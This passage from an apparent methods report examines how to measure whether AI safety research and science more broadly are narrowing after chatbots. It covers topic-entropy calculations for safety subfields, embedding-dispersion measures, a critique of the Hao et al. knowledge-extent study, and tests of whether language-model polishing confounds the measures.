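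Because the model starts from random assignments, two runs on the same papers can differ. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), which applied LDA to online discussions, overall quality scores stayed stable when the random seed changed, but the word lists of matched topics overlapped by only about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) found that the seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200, the largest number it reports on. Clustering methods also vary between runs. According to *TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a rival method, standard versions often reach an agreement of only about 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Entropy may well be steadier than the topics, because it doesn't depend on which topic is which. Researchers should still run the model at least twenty times, report the range, and be careful about naming the topic that grew. Stability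 between runs doesn't prove accuracy, since *Repeatability is not recovery* found that LDA was generally better at reproducing its own results than at finding the true topics.

Researchers can avoid much of this by writing the categories themselves. Handmade categories stay the same between runs and mean something to people in the field, but they reflect only the distinctions their writers noticed. Learned categories can pick up a topic that nobody thought to list. Smetana and Khazanovich (2026), in *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling*, combined clustering with a language model that named and refined the groups. In a manual check of a sample, 75.9% of the labels were correct. They also allowed an "Other" category for papers that fit badly. This produces tidier topics but is risky for measuring convergence, because twenty unrelated papers then count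 as one topic.

Learned categories can also make a change in wording look like a change in topic. If chatbots lead many authors to use the same stock phrases, a model based on word counts may group those phrases into a separate topic. That topic will grow after 2022 and reduce the shares of real subjects. Someone should read the top words of every topic, remove the topics that contain only style words, and rescale the remaining shares to add up to 100%.

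### Disagreement about AI research as a whole

These choices affect the results in studies of AI research. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020 with an algorithm that picks the number of topics itself. They measured diversity by balance (which includes entropy), by the total distance between topics, and by a combination of the two. Balance and the combined measure rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, while total distance grew and levelled off earlier. The same broad pattern appeared when they used LDA with 200 to 400 topics in twenty repetitions, and when they sampled only 1,000 papers from each year. Some of these checks ended in a decline, but the paper's evidence for narrowing is mostly that diversity stopped rising.

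Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, studied 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021. They fitted one model with 150 topics and allowed topic shares to depend on the year. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all topics have equal shares and close to 1 when one topic has nearly everything. The coefficient fell until about 2012 and then rose, and they think the rise may be due to the dominance of deep learning.

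They describe this U-shape as consistent with the finding of Klinger and colleagues, but between 2012 and 2017 one study shows topic shares becoming more equal and the other shows them becoming less equal. The corpora may explain some of the difference. AI researchers were adopting arXiv during those years, so papers there could have become more varied because more kinds of researchers posted them. Drawing 1,000 papers a year corrects for the number of papers but not for who posts them.

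Most signs after 2022 point away from narrowing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that the Gini coefficient across a fixed list of more than 3,000 topics fell in major fields of science. The entropy of individual scientists' papers across fields rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025. *Paper Espresso* (2026) finds that the entropy of topics in AI papers held steady at about 7.9 bits, or roughly 240 effective topics, while up to 408 new topics appeared in a month. Steady entropy doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that AI research is broadening, because the new topics must be either very small or replacing others. Neither paper rules out narrowing in a field as small as alignment.

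### Safety papers in 2020 and 2025

Silva and Oduro's conference corpus has only 34 safety papers in 2020 but 1,282 in 2025. They adapted a list of 19 subfields in seven groups from published research agendas. A language model placed each paper in a subfield, and a second model chose the same group for 85% of papers (κ = 0.83). Silva and Oduro give yearly shares for some groups but don't calculate entropy, so the effective numbers below are this report's own calculations from those shares. The three applied groups cover attacks and defences, alignment training, and threat modelling with evaluation. The remainder is scalable oversight and governance.

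| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Agent foundations (theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act) | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Three applied groups together | 18% | 60% |
| Remainder | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| Effective number, four categories | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Effective number, seven groups | at most 4.1 | about 4.7 |

For the four categories in the table, the entropy for 2020 is 0.325 + 0.306 + 0.306 + 0.214, or about 1.15, and exp(1.15) is 3.2. For 2025 it is 0.365 + 0.031 + 0.306 + 0.184, or about 0.89, and exp(0.89) is 2.4. Safety research seems to have lost about a quarter of its variety, based on the drop from 3.2 to 2.4.

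Splitting the applied groups and the remainder back into their parts reverses the result. The entropy of a finer classification is the entropy of the coarse one plus the entropy inside each category, weighted by the category's share. For 2020 the split inside the categories is unknown, but an even split gives the highest possible value:

1.15 + 0.176 × ln 3 + 0.088 × ln 2 = 1.41, so the effective number is at most 4.1

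For 2025 the split is also unknown, but the totals for 2020 to 2025 are a reasonable substitute because 59% of those papers date from 2025. The three applied groups have 549, 398 and 259 papers, with an entropy among them of 1.05, and the two remaining groups have 132 and 28, with an entropy of 0.46:

0.89 + 0.60 × 1.05 + 0.069 × 0.46 = 1.55, so the effective number is about 4.7

The change in entropy switches sign because applied work is one category in the first calculation and three in the second. Dividing it added little entropy in 2020, when it was under a fifth of the field, but a lot in 2025, when it was 60%. Interpretability, the largest category in 2020, stays whole in both calculations. The substitute split has limited effect on the result, since the applied papers would have to divide about as unevenly as 70%, 20% and 10% to cancel the rise in entropy.

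Whether safety research narrowed therefore depends on whether attacking models, training them and evaluating them count as three lines of work or one. Silva and Oduro summarise the shift as a move from understanding models to attacking or constraining them, which favours counting one. A researcher who builds training methods would probably count three. Like their definition of safety, Silva and Oduro's list of subfields is weighted towards current research. It divides threat modelling and evaluation into eight subfields but leaves agent foundations as one, so a shift from the older area to the newer ones can look like an increase in variety. A study should report the trend at two or more levels of detail, all chosen in advance.

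### Small samples look narrow

The comparison has another weakness, which is that 34 papers are very few. A small sample usually misses rare topics and over-represents others by luck, so its shares are less even than those of the field it came from. Its entropy is therefore too low on average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the error for K categories and N papers, and to a first approximation the shortfall is

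(K − 1) / 2N

For seven groups and 34 papers, the bias is 6/68, or 0.088. For 1,282 papers, it is 0.002. Adding these amounts back raises the highest possible effective number for 2020 from 4.1 to about 4.5 and leaves 2025 at 4.7, so more than half of the apparent widening disappears. With four categories, the 2020 figure rises from 3.2 to 3.3, which makes the narrowing slightly larger. In a growing field, the bias always makes the early years look too narrow, which hides later convergence.

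The problem is much worse when topics are narrow. Suppose research is always spread evenly over 100 topics, and a study samples 34 papers from one year and 1,282 from another. The effective number of topics would come out at about 27 in the first year and 96 in the second, although the true value is 100 in both.

The formula can't correct a gap that large. The usual version, the Miller-Madow correction, appears in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) and counts only the categories that occur in the sample. In this example, the 34 papers would cover about 29 of the 100 topics, and the correction would raise the effective number of topics from 27 to only about 41. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested such corrections on mutual information, which is calculated from entropies and can never be negative. When the sample was small relative to the number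 of categories, the Miller-Madow correction produced negative values. More elaborate corrections also failed, but their results looked plausible, so nobody would have noticed from the numbers alone.

The formula also assumes that each paper belongs to one topic. When papers are mixtures of topics, as in LDA, the shares fluctuate less, so the formula overstates the bias.

Subsampling avoids most of these difficulties. The analyst draws 34 papers at random from 2025, calculates the effective number, repeats this many times and compares the results with 2020. Both years then have the same bias. Klinger and colleagues used a similar method to compare research with and without company authors, drawing 1,000 papers from each set 30 times.

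For the seven groups, such draws from 2025 would average about 4.3, and a single draw would typically differ from that average by 0.4 or 0.5. The 2020 value is at most 4.1, so the widening could easily be chance. For the four categories, the draws would average about 2.3 and typically differ from that by about 0.25, so the 2020 value of 3.2 is well outside their usual range. The narrowing across the four categories is therefore too large to attribute to sample size, though labeling errors could still account for part of it.

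The same comparison is also useful with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Its inverse is also an effective number of topics, but it depends mainly on the largest ones. For the seven groups, it rises from at most 2.8 in 2020 to about 4.2 in 2025. Samples of 34 papers from 2025 would average about 3.8, so this widening is harder to attribute to chance. It comes mostly from interpretability falling from over half of the papers to a third. In entropy, which also gives weight to the small groups, the near-loss of agent foundations offsets part of that gain.

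Silva and Oduro mark years with fewer than 50 papers, including 2020, as unstable. Pooling the 160 papers from 2020–2022 into one baseline would reduce the bias for seven groups to about 0.02, but 160 papers are still too few for a model with 100 topics.

### What entropy cannot see

Entropy treats any two topics as equally different. If two kinds of probing experiment replaced governance and agent foundations and took over their shares, entropy would not change. The Rao-Stirling index, the combined measure that Klinger and colleagues used, accounts for the distance between topics by summing pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs, where pᵢ is topic i's share and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. They based the distance on how often two topics occur in the same papers. Errors in the distances affect the index, so it is best reported alongside entropy.

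Averaging papers' topic mixtures can also hide the papers becoming more alike. Suppose that in one year half of the papers are entirely about interpretability and the other half entirely about evaluation, and that a few years later every paper is half about each. The effective number of topics is 2 in both years. Papers could converge this way if AI assistants encourage every author to add the same neighbouring topic. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual papers from the entropy of the year's average mixture reveals the change, because the difference falls from ln 2 to 0.

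Topic shares and entropy also don't detect narrowing within a topic. In Silva and Oduro's classification, 761 of the 779 papers in the interpretability group have the same subfield label, "interpretability". If all of them had switched to sparse autoencoders, neither the group's share nor the field's entropy would have changed. *Paper Espresso* shows that the methods papers mention can change while their topic label stays the same. Within reinforcement learning, papers went from mentioning training on human feedback to mentioning newer methods, several of which use automatically checkable rewards. Detecting convergence within a topic requires comparing its papers by content or method.

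Entropy doesn't depend on which topics are large. If three topics have 50%, 30% and 20% of the papers and later have 20%, 50% and 30%, the entropy is unchanged. It also stays the same if one topic vanishes and another of the same size replaces it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two years' topic shares detects both kinds of change. For the four categories in the table, it is about 0.13 between 2020 and 2025, out of a maximum of 0.69.

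Shares can also make a topic seem to vanish when it has only failed to grow. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared. But the number of papers on the topic at these conferences barely changed, from 6 of 34 to about 8 of 1,282, while the rest of the field grew about 45-fold. Testing whether AI tools drove researchers away from theory therefore requires counts as well as shares, because entropy falls in the same way whether researchers leave a topic or newcomers choose others.

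## The spread of abstracts in embedding space

Embeddings can detect narrowing within a topic, which entropy misses, because they give each abstract its own position instead of a shared label. If a field's abstracts move closer together, their dispersion (how widely they are spread) falls. A poor choice of embedding model or dispersion formula can produce a false trend.

### From an abstract to a vector

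A common choice for scientific papers is SPECTER2, a language model that reads a title and abstract and outputs 768 numbers. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) describes how its developers made it. They started with SciBERT, a model that had already learned from scientific text, and trained it on six million triplets of papers from 23 fields. Each triplet contains a paper Q, a paper P⁺ that Q cites and a paper P⁻ that it doesn't. Training tries to minimise

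max(d(Q, P⁺) − d(Q, P⁻) + m, 0)

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin. Suppose that m is 1 and Q is a paper on sparse autoencoders. If the cited paper is 3 away and the uncited one is 5 away, the result is 0 and the model stays as it is. If the uncited paper is only 3.5 away, the result is 0.5, and training adjusts the model to bring the cited paper closer and push the uncited one away.

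After training, the model no longer needs citations. *SPECTER* (2020), which introduced the original version, points out that it can embed papers too new to have been cited. But the model learned similarity from citations, so it gives two abstracts similar embeddings if papers like them tend to cite each other. If alignment theorists and control engineers study the same problem without reading each other's work, the embeddings of their abstracts may therefore make their ideas seem less alike than they are.

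SPECTER2 also comes with adapters, small add-on modules for different tasks, and each one changes the embeddings. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) used one adapter for abstracts and another for search queries. A convergence study should use the same adapter for every paper and cut long abstracts at the same length in every year.

### Four measures of dispersion

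Suppose a set contains n abstracts with embeddings x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. The mean pairwise cosine distance averages one minus the cosine over all pairs:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)), summed over all pairs with i < j

Two other measures use the centroid, which is the average of all the embeddings, c = (1/n) Σ xᵢ. The mean distance to the centroid is

M = (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − c‖

Knowledge extent is the distance from the centroid to the furthest abstract:

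KE = max ‖xᵢ − c‖

The Vendi score starts from a square table K that holds the cosine of every pair of abstracts, including each abstract with itself. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on gives numbers that add up to 1 and show how the set divides among independent directions. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The Vendi score uses the formula for the effective number of topics, with eigenvalues in place of topic shares. It is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way and equals the number of abstracts if every pair has a cosine of 0. It can be read as an effective number of distinct abstracts, and calculating it doesn't require defining topics.

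A toy set shows how the measures differ. Take four abstracts with the invented embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). Each has length 1, so the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The first two have a cosine of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and a distance of 0.72, and so do the last two. The other four pairs have a cosine of 0.64 and a distance of 0.36. This gives

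D = (2 × 0.72 + 4 × 0.36) / 6 = 0.48

The centroid is (0.8, 0, 0, 0), and every abstract is 0.6 away from it, so M and KE are both 0.6.

An outlier at (0, 0, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with all the other abstracts, so adding it creates four new pairs with a distance of 1 and raises D to (2.88 + 4) / 10 = 0.69. The centroid moves to (0.64, 0, 0, 0.2). The original abstracts are now each √(0.16² + 0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.65 away from the centroid and the outlier is √(0.64² + 0.8²) = 1.02 away, so M is 0.73 and KE is 1.02.

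One outlier makes up a fifth of a set of five abstracts, so it raises every measure. The last two columns of the table show the same comparison with 250 abstracts at each of the four positions.

| | 4 abstracts | With one outlier | 1,000 abstracts | With one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.48 | 0.69 (+43%) | 0.360 | 0.362 (+0.4%) |
| Mean distance to centroid | 0.60 | 0.73 (+21%) | 0.600 | 0.601 (+0.1%) |
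| Knowledge extent | 0.60 | 1.02 (+71%) | 0.600 | 1.279 (+113%) |
| Vendi score | 2.47 | 3.40 (+38%) | 2.467 | 2.484 (+0.7%) |

In the larger set, one abstract in a thousand more than doubles the knowledge extent but barely affects the other measures. Averages have the opposite weakness, because they change little when a small group of papers converges.

A percentile of the pairwise distances is a compromise between their average and their maximum. *Embedding or bridging?* (2026) measures the variety of a paper's references as the 90th percentile of the cosine distances between them, so a few odd references can't determine the result. For the 1,000 toy abstracts, the 90th percentile of the pairwise distances is 0.72 with or without the outlier.

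### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of knowledge extent and the source of the 4.63% contraction that the University of Chicago publicised. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology to find out whether papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't.

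A language model identified the AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Its positive training examples came first from eight well-known AI journals and conferences, then from a longer list of venues that the first version of the model had identified. It classed 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as AI-augmented. Twelve experts checked 1,320 papers, with three experts labelling each one, and agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.96). Against their labels, the model had an F1-score of 0.875. This score is high only if the model finds most of the AI papers and most of the papers it flags are AI papers.

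Hao and colleagues then embedded the papers with SPECTER2. In each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, calculated the knowledge extent of both samples and repeated this 1,000 times. Across all six disciplines combined, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller within each discipline and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The AI papers also had lower entropy.

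The result held up in several further checks. In their supplement, Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis with cosine distances, with the embeddings reduced from 768 dimensions to 135, and with only the 23.6 million papers in Web of Science, a more selective database. They also sorted topics into ten tiers by factors such as funding and data availability, and AI papers were less spread out within every tier. But none of these checks used an embedding model other than SPECTER2, or replaced the maximum with an average or a percentile.

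### What the 4.63% measures

The figure compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't measure a change in any field over time. AI papers could cover a smaller range of topics than other papers without narrowing their field. Yet the paper's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", and the University of Chicago summary repeats the claim with the word "overall".

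AI papers can be closer together than other papers without noticeably narrowing the field. Suppose the mean pairwise distance is 0.38 between AI papers, 0.40 between other papers and 0.40 between an AI paper and a non-AI paper. If 0.75% of papers use AI, the chance that both papers in a random pair do is about 1 in 18,000, so the AI papers lower the field's average distance by only about 0.000001. If the average distance between an AI paper and a non-AI paper is 0.41 instead, the AI papers raise the field's average. Comparing the two groups could also miss some or all of a field's narrowing if AI tools drew everyone towards the same problems, including researchers who never used them.

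The 4.63% figure is a reduction in distance, not in the share of topics covered. Hao and colleagues describe this distance, which they call knowledge extent, as a diameter, but it is closer to a radius. In 768 dimensions, a ball whose radius shrinks by 4.63% loses almost all of its volume. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Claims about AI and science* (2026), sensibly advised readers to treat the paper's numbers as specific to their context.

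Hao and colleagues also left out mathematics and computer science, including alignment, because most papers in those fields that mention AI are about developing it rather than using it. Their classifier would probably flag nearly every alignment paper, leaving almost none to compare them with.

Most of the evidence also predates chatbots. Only 4.8 million of the papers, about 12%, were published since 2023. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in those papers alone, though they warn that results for such a short period may be less significant. Even in these recent papers, AI mostly meant techniques other than language models. In 2023, language models ranked sixth among the AI methods mentioned in abstracts, behind older tools such as image-recognition networks and random forests. By 2025 they had risen to third. A chemist who wrote a whole paper with a chatbot but didn't mention AI in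 the abstract would count as a non-user, a limitation that Hao and colleagues acknowledge.

### One extreme paper per sample

Knowledge extent depends on the single furthest paper in each sample of 1,000. That paper could be a publisher's notice that ended up in the abstract field, or a paper filed under the wrong discipline, rather than a bold piece of research. Such texts are probably rarer among the AI papers, which had to contain recognisable AI vocabulary to be selected. If one in 1,000 of the non-AI texts is of this kind, 63% of samples will contain at least one. Because that is more than half of the samples, these texts would determine the median extent of the non-AI papers.

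Repeating the draw 1,000 times gives a precise estimate of the typical maximum, but the maximum still depends on unusual papers. The study's very small p-values are also weaker evidence than they look, because the samples reuse the same papers. A thousand samples of 1,000 papers make a million draws per discipline, more than three times the number of AI papers in all six disciplines combined. Drawing more samples would make the p-values even smaller without adding evidence.

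Relying on extremes also weakens another of the study's results. Among pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work, Hao and colleagues report that the closest two papers that don't cite each other are 76.51% closer than the closest two that do, and they take this as a sign of duplicated research. But they had about 539 million pairs that don't cite each other and 52 million that do, and the minimum distance in a larger set tends to be lower by chance alone.

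The lower entropy of the AI papers is better evidence of concentration because a few outliers have little effect on it. Reporting the 90th percentile of the distances to the centroid, and reading the papers furthest from it in a few dozen samples, would show how much of the 4.63% comes from outliers.

### Objections and a counterexample

A Google DeepMind employee raised another objection in the comments on Programmable Mutter's essay about the study. The classifier picks out papers that share a technical vocabulary, and SPECTER2 embeddings are computed from the same titles and abstracts, so the selected papers would lie closer together regardless of their findings. He added that AI may suit only certain areas, in which case its users' work would look narrow even if the tools hadn't changed anyone's choice of problem.

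The comparison within tiers partly addresses the point about suitable areas, because AI papers covered less ground even among topics with similar amounts of data. It doesn't address the point about vocabulary. Henry Farrell, who writes the blog, replied that he reads the study as a claim about how scientists currently use AI, not about what AI must do to science. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem.

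A placebo test could settle whether the contraction is specific to AI. Papers selected by a shared vocabulary should look narrower than a random sample, even if the vocabulary has nothing to do with AI. Hao and colleagues already have a suitable group, the papers with "nano" in their titles, which they used to check their citation results. If the knowledge extent of those papers is also about 5% smaller than that of other papers, the contraction among AI papers would be weak evidence of an effect specific to AI.

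The same commenter pointed to a result in the study that seems to favour widening. Hao and colleagues found that the papers citing an AI paper spread 3.46% further around it than the papers citing a non-AI paper do. They conclude that the contraction doesn't come from the follow-on research. The commenter suggests that AI papers supply tools that scientists in many areas can use. Both readings can be true, since a narrow set of methods papers can support a wide range of later work.

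The study can't establish that AI caused the difference, as its authors acknowledge and New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) also reported. James Evans, one of the authors, told the station that science is narrowing around what the tools can do. That explanation fits the study's finding that AI use is more common in topics with plenty of data. But the finding would fit equally well if scientists in those topics adopted AI because it suited work they were already doing.

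Evidence from a single tool points the other way. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known, shifting attention towards less-studied proteins. They found no such shift in early drug development. They don't measure dispersion, but they compare the same proteins before and after the tool arrived, which is closer to the evidence needed to test a claim about narrowing. Their result and the 4.63% could both be right, because a tool that supplies missing data may widen research while tools that depend on existing data narrow it.

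### Measuring alignment abstracts

A study of alignment would compare dispersion before and after chatbots, using samples of equal size. Equal samples matter most for knowledge extent, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare, distant paper. Suppose one in 200 alignment papers each year is far from the rest. A sample of 34 papers, the size of Silva and Oduro's 2020 set, would include at least one such paper 16% of the time. A sample of 1,282, the size of their 2025 set, would include at least one 99.8% of the time. Knowledge extent would then rise sharply even if the field hadn't changed, which could hide a real narrowing.

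The Vendi score also tends to rise with sample size, since it can't exceed the number of abstracts. The mean distance to the centroid is slightly too low in small samples, by about 1.5% for 34 papers, because the centroid is calculated from those same papers. Only the mean pairwise distance has the same expected value at every sample size, which makes it the best main measure. If the embeddings have length 1, it can also be calculated quickly, without comparing every pair, as n/(n − 1) × (1 − ‖c‖²), where n is the number of abstracts and c is their centroid.

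A study using Silva and Oduro's corpus could repeatedly draw 100 safety papers from 2020–2022 and 100 from 2023–2025, as with entropy. The periods should be equally long because subjects drift from year to year, so three years of papers will usually be more spread out than one. Comparing a three-year baseline with 2025 alone could make the field look narrower only because the second period is shorter.

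A raw change in dispersion is also hard to interpret. SPECTER2 was trained on papers from 23 fields, so abstracts from one small field may all lie close together, and a fall of 0.01 could be trivial or important. Researchers could choose twenty pairs of alignment papers they consider nearly the same project and twenty pairs they consider unrelated, then calculate the average distance between paired papers in each group. A fall in dispersion is easier to interpret as a fraction of the difference between those two averages.

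At least two embedding models are necessary, preferably trained in different ways. SPECTER2 could be paired with a general-purpose model such as Qwen3 or Nomic, which *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* compares it with. Benchmark scores can be too close to help much in choosing a single model. In *SciRepEval* (2022), systems built on two different scientific models reached best average scores of 70.6 and 71.0. Absolute distances from different models aren't comparable, but the direction of a trend and its approximate size relative to the scale should be. If only SPECTER2 shows narrowing, the cause may be specific to citation-trained embeddings. Writing style may also affect all embedding models, so narrowing in both doesn't prove that ideas have converged.

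New subjects can also distort the measured spread. A model can embed any abstract, but it may not have learned to tell recent lines of work apart. It might place papers on jailbreaks, sparse autoencoders and scheming close together because they all mention language models, and the field would seem to narrow as those subjects grew. It might also scatter papers on one new subject according to the older meanings of their words, which would look like widening. Using a newer model doesn't remove the problem, because it may distinguish recent subjects more finely than older ones.

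SPECTER2's training could bias the early years in particular. If some alignment papers from 2020 were in its training triplets, training pulled their embeddings towards those of the papers they cite, many of which are also alignment papers. This didn't happen to papers written after the training data ended, so the early field could look too compact, which would hide a later narrowing. A model that didn't learn from citations should be free of this bias, which is another reason to use one alongside SPECTER2.

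An analyst can use human judgements to check whether an embedding model works equally well across the years studied. Researchers read three abstracts from the same year and decide which of two is closer in content to the third, and the analyst counts how often the embedding distances match their choice. With 200 comparisons per period, a drop in agreement from 85% to 70% would be well beyond chance. Dispersion in the later period would then partly reflect the model's errors, and the trend in dispersion wouldn't be reliable until a better model produced the same result.

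## Telling shared wording from shared ideas

The dispersion of abstracts can fall because language models polish everyone's prose towards one style, even if the research stays as varied as before. A study therefore has to estimate how much of the fall could be due to polishing before it reports that ideas have converged.

### What polishing does to prose

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish 1,000 arXiv abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories written before ChatGPT. The rewrites had very similar embeddings to the originals but varied much less in style. Across datasets and models, the variance of writing complexity fell by 21 to 50%. They also tracked 80,238 computer science abstracts on arXiv, where this variance was already falling before ChatGPT and fell faster afterwards, so some of the convergence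 in style has another cause.

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports that polishing abstracts with a language model made their vocabulary more sophisticated and their sentence structure simpler. The test used 1,000 abstracts from 2020, written by Chinese authors who were not native English speakers. The effect was the same with several models and prompts, and for abstracts written by native speakers.

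Editing a model's draft doesn't fully remove the style it shares with other machine-written drafts. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited machine-written text to suit their own style. Their edited texts were still closer in style to other participants' edited texts than to their own unaided writing.

### How much embeddings depend on wording

Polishing matters partly because embeddings record style as well as content. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) compared 73 versions of one story about a bus journey, each written by Raymond Queneau in a different style, with 73 very short news stories on different events, all written by Félix Fénéon in a single style. In English, the embeddings of the news stories were more spread out than those of the bus stories for 11 of 12 models, so topic mattered more than style.

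Icard and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite all the bus stories in Fénéon's style. This should have reduced dispersion, but dispersion rose significantly for six of the twelve models. The texts are short and literary, and the distances come from a two-dimensional projection, so the effect sizes probably don't apply to abstracts. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume two embedding models respond to style in the same way.

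Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a small general-purpose embedding model on 8,327 sets of three texts: an original, a faithful rewrite in different words, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The model placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of the sets. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the gap, but the near-copies were also well ahead when the rewrites were shorter. Such a model could therefore rate two alignment abstracts with the same phrasing and opposite findings as almost identical.

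### The rewriting test

The rewriting test directly measures how much wording affects an indicator. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, used it to check a result about US research grants. They studied about 5,700 confidential proposals submitted by two universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and about 131,000 public awards from those agencies. They estimated language-model use from the vocabulary of each abstract. They measured an abstract's distinctiveness as its average cosine distance, using SPECTER2 embeddings, from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

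Grants with more signs of language-model use were less distinctive, even when compared with other grants by the same investigator. An increase in use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. The same association held among the confidential proposals, many of which were never funded.

The drop could have come from polishing alone, so Qian and colleagues tested that possibility in five steps.

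1. They took 6,000 public abstracts of grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.
2. They had GPT-3.5 reduce each abstract to a list of bullet points.
3. They had the model expand the bullet points into a full text of about the original length.
4. They embedded the originals and the rewrites with SPECTER2.
5. They calculated the average distance of both versions from the grants that the same agency had funded in 2020.

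The averages for originals and rewrites were nearly the same at both agencies. Expanding bullet points changes the wording more than ordinary polishing does, so this result is fairly good evidence that style alone didn't make the later grants less distinctive. Qian and colleagues conclude that the grants probably converged in substance.

The researchers don't claim that language models caused this, since investigators may use a model more for projects that were already closer to the mainstream. The association also depends on how they estimated use. It lost statistical significance when they built the estimate from Gemini's vocabulary instead of GPT-3.5's. They suggest that Gemini matches the tools of 2023 less well.

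### What the test leaves open

For a study of convergence, the main gap is that Qian and colleagues measured how far the rewrites were from older grants, not how far they were from one another. If embeddings have length 1, the average cosine distance from an abstract **x** to a set of older texts is

1 − **x** · **c**

where **c** is the centroid of the older texts. Rewriting can move **x** a long way at right angles to **c** without changing this number.

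The four toy abstracts from the discussion of dispersion show how much this could hide. They were (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). If the older grants have their centroid at (0.8, 0, 0, 0), each abstract is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 away from them on average. Suppose that rewriting shrinks every ±0.6 to ±0.36 and gives all four abstracts 0.48 on the last coordinate, as a common style might. Each is still 0.36 away from the older grants, but the mean distance between the four falls from 0.48 to 0.17. The test would find no effect of style, although style had removed almost two thirds of the dispersion.

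This could happen in practice, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' revisions moved student essays in roughly the same direction. Comparing the mean pairwise distance among the 6,000 rewrites with that among the originals would answer the question for these grants.

The comparison is also less exact than it looks because Qian and colleagues report the test in raw distances but the main result in percentiles. If most abstracts lie at similar distances from past grants, a shift too small to see on a chart of averages could still equal several percentile points.

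The test covers one embedding model, one rewriting model and one kind of text. SPECTER2 was trained on citations, so it may be less sensitive to style than general-purpose models are, and Icard and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the test for each model. Forum posts are often informal and digressive, so polishing could change them more than it changes a grant abstract. The nearest evidence comes from the Reddit stories that Sourati and colleagues polished, but those are fiction. The reported similarity is also between each story and its own rewrite, so it doesn't show whether the rewrites moved closer to one another in embedding space.

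### Matching passages in 26,400 papers

Comparing passages instead of whole abstracts can show what two papers have in common. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, searched CORE, a database of open-access papers, for eight terms, including "machine learning", "chemistry" and "psychology". For each term they took the first 300 suitable papers from every year between 2015 and 2025, or 26,400 in total. They compared each target paper with a pool of 3,000 papers on the same term, 600 from each of the five preceding years. The pool has to stay the same size, or later papers would have more earlier work to resemble.

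They divided the middle part of each paper into overlapping passages of 160 words and embedded them with a general-purpose model. A passage from a target paper matched an earlier passage only if the pair met all of these conditions:

- The cosine of their embeddings was at least 0.84.
- They had at least six specialised terms in common, which made up at least 10% of the terms in whichever passage had fewer.
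- They had no run of five identical words in common.
- The papers had no author in common and were not versions of the same work.

The third condition excludes copied sentences, so the matches should mostly be passages that cover similar material in different words. Doron-Arad and Mossel then calculated coverage, the share of a target paper's words that fall inside at least one matched passage.

| | 2015–2020 average | 2025 | Ratio |
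|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in CORE, eight terms | 0.432% | 1.343% | 3.11 |
| Coverage in Europe PMC, three terms | 1.556% | 2.972% | 1.91 |
| Coverage in arXiv papers on language and machine learning | about 0.12% | about 0.34% | about 2.8 |
| Same-idea pairs a year in CORE | 25.8 | 139 | 5.38 |

Europe PMC is a separate database, and its sample shared very few papers with the CORE sample, so the second row is an independent replication. The arXiv papers are the closest to alignment research, but that row is weaker evidence because their comparison pool grew over time.

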